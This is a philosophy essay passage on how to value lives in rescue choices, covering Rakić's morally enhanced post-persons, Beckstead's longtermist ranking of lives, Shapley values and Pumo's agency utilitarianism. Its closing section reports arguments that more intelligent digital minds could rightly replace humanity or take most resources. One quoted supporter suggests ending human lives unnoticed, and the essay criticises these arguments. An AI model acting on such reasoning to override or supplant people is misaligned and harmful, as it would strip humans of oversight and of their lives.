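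Vojin Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, distinguishes post-persons from ordinary people by their will. Ordinary people often know what they ought to do but fail to do it. Rakić imagines being so tired that he takes the last seat on a bus ahead of a heavily pregnant woman. A post-person, as he defines one, would always act on her moral beliefs. He regards this as a difference in kind, like that between an animal that can't reason about morality and a person who can.

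Rakić argues that morally enhanced post-persons probably wouldn't wipe us out. Many of us would hesitate to exterminate chimpanzees or dogs, so morally better beings should be even more reluctant to exterminate us. They might also feel indebted to us for choosing to create them, which is one of his reasons for wanting moral enhancement to be voluntary. But he admits that they might sacrifice some of us in supreme emergencies or for supreme opportunities, so his argument offers more reassurance about humanity's survival than about any individual's safety.

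It offers even less if we consider what a post-person might believe. Suppose the surgeon who could save two patients with B's organs believes that she should always save as many lives as possible. If she is an ordinary person, she might be too horrified to act on that belief. Rakić would see her hesitation as a failure to do what she believed was right. A post-person with the same belief would kill B without hesitating, even if she didn't think that B had a lower status than her patients or that his right had weakened. If someone's moral beliefs are mistaken, making her act on them more reliably makes her more dangerous.

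Rakić could reply that moral enhancement would also improve her understanding of morality. In that case, she would spare B if he has a right that the benefit to two patients can't override, and kill him if consequentialism is true and his death would have no other bad effects. We therefore can't show that sacrificing B is impermissible by saying that morally perfect beings would refrain from it, because we would have to know whether it was permissible before we could predict what they would do.

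Rakić also offers what he calls a deductive argument. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than ordinary persons, and post-persons are morally enhanced, so post-persons make better moral judgements than we do. He concludes that even if they decided to annihilate us, their decision would be morally superior to our wish to survive. He also thinks we have a duty to create post-persons, because we have a duty to improve our moral judgements.

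The syllogism is valid, but it doesn't support either of those conclusions. Somebody who generally makes better judgements can still be wrong in a particular case. A duty to improve our own judgement doesn't obviously require us to create other beings with better judgement, particularly if they might kill us. Rakić regards the wish to survive whatever the consequences as understandable but not morally justified. But a person can object to being killed without having that wish, because killing him may violate a right he has.

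Suppose two post-persons have the same abilities, but only the first would kill B to save two patients. The second thinks it wrong to kill him even when his death would do more good. If there are no other effects, one more person will survive with the first, so the priority reading gives us more reason to preserve her. But B would be much safer with the second, and ordinary people would have good reason to prefer her even though she would do less good.

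## Long-run effects and agency as measures of value since 2013

Anyone choosing whose life to save can ask which survivor would do more good, and the answer depends partly on how far ahead they look. A rescuer who looks a few years ahead will think about a researcher's patients or a father's children. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) looked millions of years ahead and came to doubt many donors' assumption that saving a life in a rich country matters no more than saving one in a poor country.

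### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead begins by giving humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. These figures imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. If the average future century goes at least as well as the last one, the future is at least 100 million times as important as everything that happened in the last century. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years.

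The calculation assumes that extra centuries of good lives make history better, that a century's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on how other centuries go, and that a chance of something good is worth its expected value. People who think we have no reason to create happy people will reject the first assumption. Beckstead defends these assumptions through much of the dissertation, but claims only that his conclusion could well be true and deserves more attention.

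Ordinary good deeds can affect this future through what Beckstead calls ripple effects. If a child is cured of blindness, he will have a better life. He will also do more productive work, his parents will have more free time, and the people they help will help others. Many economies have grown steadily for two centuries, so such benefits may grow too. A benefit that grew by 2 per cent a year would be about 50 times as large after 200 years. In the notation used earlier, *s* (an agent's net effect on everyone else) now covers everyone who will ever live and may be far larger than *w*, the good in the agent's own life.

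Beckstead found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. This applies the priority reading of the scaling view to whole populations. He also came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was less important relative to other things than he had believed, because he expected it to have very little effect on the far future.

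He also suggests that hospice care and anaesthetics for animals, which help those who can do little for others, may have much smaller ripple effects than improving people's computers. A dying patient's pain still counts on this view, since it is part of *w*, but making a computer slightly faster could outweigh relieving that pain if enough people in the distant future benefited.

Beckstead's argument about rich countries is weaker than the rest of his dissertation because it relies on innovation and productivity, which are mainly reasons to expect faster development. He distinguishes speeding up development, which brings the same future sooner, from changing the world's trajectory, which brings a different one. Preventing extinction changes the trajectory, and teaching the next generation better values might too. He argues that preventing extinction is much more important in itself than speeding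 up development.

He does think faster development could affect the risk of extinction. In a speculative calculation, he supposes that the next century has a 1 per cent chance of a war between nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If humanity got through this period a year sooner and so cut the risk of war by a hundredth, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. With 10 billion years at stake, that is a gain of 100 expected years of civilisation. But he admits that somebody else's calculation might show a loss of 100 years, for instance because dangerous technology would arrive sooner. If so, the greater productivity of people in rich countries would be a reason against saving them first.

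### Equal lives and unequal effects

Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, attacked this passage in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres argued that Beckstead's remarks could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy, in the academic sense of social arrangements that preserve white people's advantages. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of our most important moral tasks. In an interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (Current Affairs, 2023), Torres extended the attack to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

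Beckstead's argument has no racial premise. In the twelfth century it might have favoured saving a scholar in Anatolia over a villager in Britain, because Anatolia had better engineers. It also differs from Rashdall's argument for sacrificing most of humanity to a "higher life", since Beckstead values saving productive people for their effects on others and doesn't claim their own lives are better. But if governments and charities acted on Beckstead's comparison today, many of the people given lower priority would belong to the groups Rashdall was willing to sacrifice. Torres is right to worry about that, even if "white supremacy" is a misleading name for the reasoning.

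Defenders of Beckstead replied that his conclusion follows even if all lives have equal intrinsic value. In the same way, rescuing the drowning researcher did more good than rescuing the factory worker because the researcher did more for other people, although their own lives were equally good. The two rescues could be equally valuable only if the factory worker's life were worth more in itself.

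This reply is correct about how much good each rescue does, provided we can predict the effects, but it doesn't settle whom we should save. If hospitals and charities favoured productive people, those people would become healthier and more productive still, which would seem to justify favouring them again, while the neglected fell further behind. Wide inequality might also make societies less stable, and instability has indirect effects too. A utilitarian can therefore accept that one rescue would do more immediate good and still want institutions to ignore the difference.

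Some critics would object even if favouring the rich had no such side effects. A worker may be less productive because colonial rulers took her country's wealth or because her government never built a school. Giving her lower priority for being less productive would make her suffer twice for the same injustice. This complaint is about what we owe her, so counting bad side effects doesn't capture it. Beckstead explicitly set aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice, so he didn't show that anyone ought to act on his comparison.

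He also recognised that it is often hard to tell in advance who will be unproductive, and took this as a reason to expect benefits from helping people in general. This argument works better against ranking individuals than against ranking countries, because a donor can't predict whether a particular child will become an inventor but can easily look up which country she lives in. Comparing people by country has the same defect as Crouch's proposal to rank professions, because it judges each person by the average of a group.

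*The toxic ideology of longtermism* argues more broadly that longtermism diverts attention from present misery and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen (2020) argues that utilitarianism seems to require us to improve the long-term future, rather than transfer resources to people in extreme poverty as philosophers had assumed. This obligation would override any to help people who are badly off now. On that view, the poor patient would rarely lose to a rich patient, because a programme for tracking asteroids or preventing pandemics would take priority over both.

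Dismissing Beckstead's 100 trillion years is not enough to answer this argument. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that trillions of people are still to come even if humanity lasts only as long as an average mammal species. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the importance of the far future follows from a much broader range of moral and empirical views than earlier versions of the argument assumed. But one can think that future people matter enormously without thinking that saving people in rich countries is a good way to help them.

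### A break-even point

When Beckstead says "other things being equal", he sets aside the cost of saving each life, which differs greatly. He knew this, and as a graduate student he gave a tenth of his stipend to charities working on global poverty.

The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best programmes in poor countries, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria, save a life for roughly $5,000. Health services in rich countries already use most of the cheap ways to save lives. Economists at the University of York estimated that England's health service gained about one extra year of healthy life for every £13,000 it spent at the margin in 2008. At that rate, 40 healthy years would now cost about $1 million after inflation, though this figure is rough. Some safety measures cost far more. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than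 $13 million when it assesses them.

If saving a life costs $1 million in a rich country and $5,000 in a poor one, the money that saves one person in the rich country could save 200 in the poor one. Suppose everyone saved has an equally good life ahead, and count the good in that life as 1 unit. Let *P* be the long-run benefit to others of saving one person in the poor country, and *R* the same for the rich country. A million dollars then buys 1 + *R* units of good in the rich country and 200 × (1 + *P*) in the poor one. The two amounts are equal when *R* = 199 + 200*P*.

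| Long-run benefit per life saved in the poor country (*P*) | Benefit per life needed in the rich country (*R*) | *R* divided by *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | 399 |
| 10 | 2,199 | about 220 |
| 1,000 | 200,199 | about 200 |

Because saving the person in the rich country costs 200 times as much, the long-run benefit of doing so must always be more than 200 times as large. The required multiple is higher when long-run benefits are small, because the 200 people's own lives then make up more of what is at stake. At $13 million per life, the long-run benefit would have to be more than 2,600 times as large.

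A 200-fold difference is possible, but productivity alone probably wouldn't produce it. Output per person in the United States is more than 100 times that in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at market exchange rates, and around 50 times after adjusting for prices. Innovation is more concentrated than output, so the gap in long-run effects could be larger than the gap in income. But few of the people hospitals save are inventors, and many are retired, whereas malaria mostly kills young children.

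Beckstead's speculative figure is that bringing the future forward by a year is worth 100 years of civilisation. If everyone contributes equally to progress and future populations are the size of ours, each year of one person's life leads to 100 expected years of life for others. Suppose someone in a rich country contributes five times the average, and someone in a poor country a twentieth of it. Then *R* is 500 and *P* is 5. Saving the person in the rich country is worth 501 units and saving the one in the poor country is worth 6, a ratio of about 84 in favour of the rich country, which supports Beckstead's comparison. But a million dollars would still do more than twice as much good in the poor country, because it would save 200 lives worth 1,200 units in total, compared with 501 for one life in the rich country.

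If faster development instead shortens civilisation by 100 years, the rescue in the rich country is worth −499 and each rescue in the poor country is worth −4. The best choice would then be to let everyone die, which is a good reason not to use such figures to choose whom to save. A small change in a guess about nuclear war or new technology can turn an enormous benefit into an enormous harm, while the good in the 200 people's own lives is much less uncertain.

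### Whose contribution is it?

Even if we could predict the future, it would be hard to say how much of it was due to one person. Beckstead points out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison only made electric light arrive sooner.

A counterfactual contribution also depends on who else is available. Suppose ten patients in a remote village will die without treatment, and the only available doctor needs the only available pilot to fly her there. If either is missing, all ten patients die, so each has a counterfactual contribution of ten lives. Their contributions add up to 20 lives, although there are only ten patients. Now suppose instead that two doctors already live in the village and either could treat everyone. If one leaves, nobody dies, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, although together they save ten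 lives.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem with the totals. We imagine people joining the group one at a time, credit each with the difference their arrival makes, and average that credit over every possible order. The pilot adds nothing if he arrives first and ten if he arrives second, so he averages five, and so does the doctor. With the two village doctors, whoever arrives first adds ten and the other adds nothing, so each also averages five.

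| Who could save the ten patients? | Each person's counterfactual contribution | Each person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot and a doctor, only by working together | 10 | 5 |
| Either of two doctors, working alone | 0 | 5 |

Shapley values always add up to what the group achieves, which makes them useful for sharing credit or pay, but they are a poor guide to whom to rescue. If the pilot is drowning and the doctor is safe, all ten patients depend on the pilot's rescue, even though the pilot's Shapley value is only five. If one of the village doctors is drowning and the other is safe, rescuing her would save her own life but no patients' lives.

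If both village doctors are drowning, ten lives depend on getting at least one of them out. Once the rescuer has saved one, the other's counterfactual contribution falls from ten to zero, although her skill hasn't changed. This is compatible with the priority reading, which is about the reasons to save someone in particular circumstances. On the status reading, more useful people's interests count for more, so even her headaches would matter less because her colleague had been rescued, which would be very strange. A defender of the status reading would do better to base status on ability, which doesn't change during the rescue, but then status would no longer track how much good someone will do.

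### Ability and willingness

Someone with great ability may not use it, or may use it to do harm. Suppose one person could affect others by 100 units and has a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm. Her expected effect is 60 − 40, or 20 units. A second person could affect others by only 30 units but has a 90 per cent chance of doing good and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. His expected effect is 27 − 3, or 24 units, so we should expect more good from the less capable person.

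If we made the first person ten times as powerful, her expected effect would rise to 200. But if her chance of doing good were only 40 per cent, her expected effect would be −20, and the same increase in power would lower it to −200. Greater ability magnifies a person's expected effect, whether good or bad. If we valued people only for their ability, we would rank a brilliant tyrant above a kind nurse, and rank him even higher if his army grew.

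Long-run effects are even harder to forecast from intentions. Beckstead says that nobody could have predicted how long the effects of Jesus's life would persist, and that the influence of Marxism may also have changed the course of history. Over a thousand years, a well-meaning person might do great harm, or a person seen as a failure in his own time might do great good. This uncertainty is a reason to give good character and reliable short-term benefits more weight than they would get in a simple forecast.

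### Agency utilitarianism

Pumo, in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, tries to value agents by the possibilities they open for everyone, while accounting for how replaceable they are and whether their goals are harmful. Chase Carter, who edited the essay for an online debate in 2024, describes the theory in the introduction as extremely speculative and concedes that nothing in the text justifies its confident tone.

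Pumo uses "agency" to mean a physical property of systems that tracks the causal impact of information, not a free will that escapes the laws of nature. Two marbles could roll along the same path, one guided by gravity alone and the other equipped with an engine and an algorithm that selects the path. Both are deterministic, but in Pumo's view only the second chooses where to go. Since agency in this sense doesn't require feelings, an agent that felt nothing could still have moral value.

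For an individual, agency means having choices, which Pumo measures by their number and by how far their effects could spread. For the world, agency means the range of states it could reach. A free society has more agency than a slave society because its members have more choices and more can happen in it.

This total can exceed the sum of what agents can do separately. Pumo argues that if we kept all the cells of a human body alive in separate boxes, no number of boxes would have the possibilities open to one human being. We can illustrate this with ten two-position switches. They offer 20 settings if we count them one by one, but 1,024 if we connect them to a machine that does something different for every combination. Much of an agent's value depends on what it makes possible in combination with others.

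Pumo draws several conclusions about whom to save:

- If two beings differ only in intelligence and we can save just one, we should prefer the more intelligent, because it will open more possibilities for everyone.
- The easier a being is to copy, the less urgent it is to save any one copy. If an intelligent machine has exact backups and a less intelligent being has none, we may have to save the less intelligent one.
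- A powerful agent whose goals would destroy other agents' possibilities has negative value. Pumo's examples are Hitler and an imaginary machine that would turn the universe into paperclips, both of which are "net worse than a rock".

The discount for copies works much like counterfactual contribution. Suppose permanently losing a machine would reduce the world's agency by 100 units, and losing a person would reduce it by 30. If there is a 95 per cent chance of restoring the machine from a backup, the expected loss from destroying this copy is only 5 units, so we should save the person. Pumo adds that copies which have developed differently may count as separate individuals, since a backup no longer replaces them.

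"The negative value of destructive agents" discusses the brilliant tyrant, whose greater ability makes him worse because he will close off more of other people's possibilities. Pumo says that only the harmful goal has negative value, so it would be best to remove the goal and keep the rest of the mind. If that is impossible, Pumo finds it acceptable to destroy the whole mind to protect less capable but better-disposed beings.

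This measure is much more plausible than one based on ability alone, but it is unclear why agency should be the ultimate goal. Pumo argues that more choice helps people get almost anything they might want. That shows choice is good as a means, in Moore's sense, but something useful for nearly every purpose may still have no value of its own. The measure also undervalues some good lives. If a woman is happy in her garden but her choices have little effect beyond it, her life adds little to the total, however much she enjoys it.

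### Does total agency protect the less capable?

Pumo considers a version of the sacrifice objection: if agency is what matters, a superintelligent machine might seem more valuable than all the plants, animals and people it could destroy. Pumo replies that we can't judge the machine apart from its goals. The aim is to maximise agency for all, and a machine that wiped out everybody else would be working against that aim. Pumo compares this to chess, where a queen is usually worth more than a pawn, but a player should sacrifice the queen if that protects a pawn that is about to win the game.

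The framework also includes the Non-Tool Principle, under which we shouldn't use something as a tool if it could be an independent agent. Using an arm as a tool wastes nothing because it can do almost nothing apart from its owner, whereas a slave could act independently and the owner suppresses that ability. Pumo thinks this is wrong even if the owner has designed the slave to feel constant bliss, because what the slave could have become matters too, not only what the slave now wants. Pumo condemns factory farming for the same reason, even if farmers could breed animals that felt no pain.

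These arguments protect B from conquerors and slave owners, but they don't clearly protect him when his death would increase total agency. Suppose a surgeon could use B's organs to save two people who would each open at least as many possibilities as he would, and nobody else would ever find out. Killing B would serve the surgeon's goal of increasing agency for all, which is not a destructive goal.

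Taking his organs seems to use him as a tool, so the principle appears to forbid it. But Pumo defends the principle by saying that treating independent agents as tools lowers total agency, and that free agents and specialised tools could do anything a slave can do. Neither claim need be true here, since the total would rise and, by hypothesis, nothing else could replace B's organs in time. If the principle is only a guide to increasing total agency, the surgeon should ignore it in this case. If it holds even when breaking it would increase the total, it works like one of Nozick's side constraints and needs a defence that doesn't appeal to the total.

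The principle protects people even less from harms that don't involve using them. Suppose an isolated village stands on the only site for a dam that would give millions of people electricity, education and far more choices, and the villagers can't be moved in time. Flooding the village would kill them without using them. Pumo values diversity and treats irreplaceable things as more important, so the villagers' distinctive way of life would count heavily in their favour, but a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it.

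Pumo could answer that a society that killed people in this way would spread fear and make cooperation harder, so total agency would usually fall. That is probably true, but B would then be safe only as long as the killing had those effects, as he is under ordinary utilitarianism.

Beings with few choices left fare worse under Pumo's view than under utilitarianism. Pumo objects to suffering because it signals that an agent is getting what it doesn't want, and because it drains attention, causes trauma and makes people afraid to act. These are good reasons to treat a young person's chronic pain. But a man who will die tomorrow has almost no future choices for pain to destroy, so relieving his pain would add very little to total agency. Pumo asks what to do about beings with little agency and a great capacity to suffer, but answers mainly that reducing suffering and increasing agency usually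 go together. They often don't in a hospice, where most of us think pain matters just as much as it does elsewhere.

### Digital minds and more intelligent successors

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that digital minds could outrank us in a different way, as "super-beneficiaries" that would gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might need less to live on, think faster, feel stronger pleasures or copy themselves quickly.

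Super-beneficiaries' claim to resources would come from *w*, as with Nozick's utility monster. A super-beneficiary could have this claim even if it spent its whole existence enjoying music and never helped anybody, whereas Pumo would value it mainly for the possibilities it opened to others. Shulman and Bostrom separately consider minds with a higher moral status than ours, or a higher *m*, whose interests would count for more even when they gained no more well-being. A digital mind might therefore have a strong claim to electricity without being useful, and an extremely useful one might have no well-being at all.

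They also suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep the remaining 0.01 per cent. The total well-being of digital minds would be almost as high as if they had everything, and in a vastly richer economy, humans might still live better than they do now. This would appeal to anyone who gives some weight to more than one moral view. A strict utilitarian would have to give digital minds the last 0.01 per cent too, if they would gain more from it than humans.

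Some effective altruists have asked whether it would be bad for more intelligent machines to replace us. The case for replacement is that humans can shape the future better than other animals because we are more intelligent, so beings more intelligent than us might do better still. They might also be better at discovering moral truths, if there are any. One supporter of this argument said that if humanity in 2100 decided never to leave Earth or use more energy, he would welcome our painless extinction so that happier digital minds could use the resources.

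Part of the disagreement concerns what such machines would want. Critics argued that human concern for strangers has an unusual history. It may have begun with care for relatives, spread to partners who returned favours, and then widened as gossip gave people a reason to protect their reputations. A machine with a different history might be very intelligent and never acquire this concern. Supporters answered that machines trained on human writing would probably absorb some human values. This is reasonable, but the values they absorb might not include the ones that would make the future good.

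In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital intelligence or enhanced humans is inevitable, partly because the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to view this positively. But even if intelligence tends to bring power, his argument doesn't show that the powerful will use it well.

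In "Convergence and Compromise", also from 2025, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill (who wrote about the drowning researcher as Will Crouch) doubted that everyone would come to aim at what is really good, even with much better information and advice. People may start from different values and reason their way to different conclusions, and someone who discovers what is right may not want to do it. They were writing about human society, but the same doubts apply to our successors, since a machine could understand every argument for kindness and still prefer other goals.

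Suppose our successors would be kinder than we are and would fill the galaxy with good lives. A critic of replacing humanity pointed out that the same reasoning could have defended European colonists who killed the native peoples of the Americas, on the grounds that the land could then support far more people living longer and more comfortable lives. A supporter replied that killing causes suffering, so a wise machine would find a better way, perhaps by persuading us or ending our lives without our noticing. But the colonists would still have wronged the native peoples if they had killed them all painlessly in their sleep, however many people later lived well on the land.
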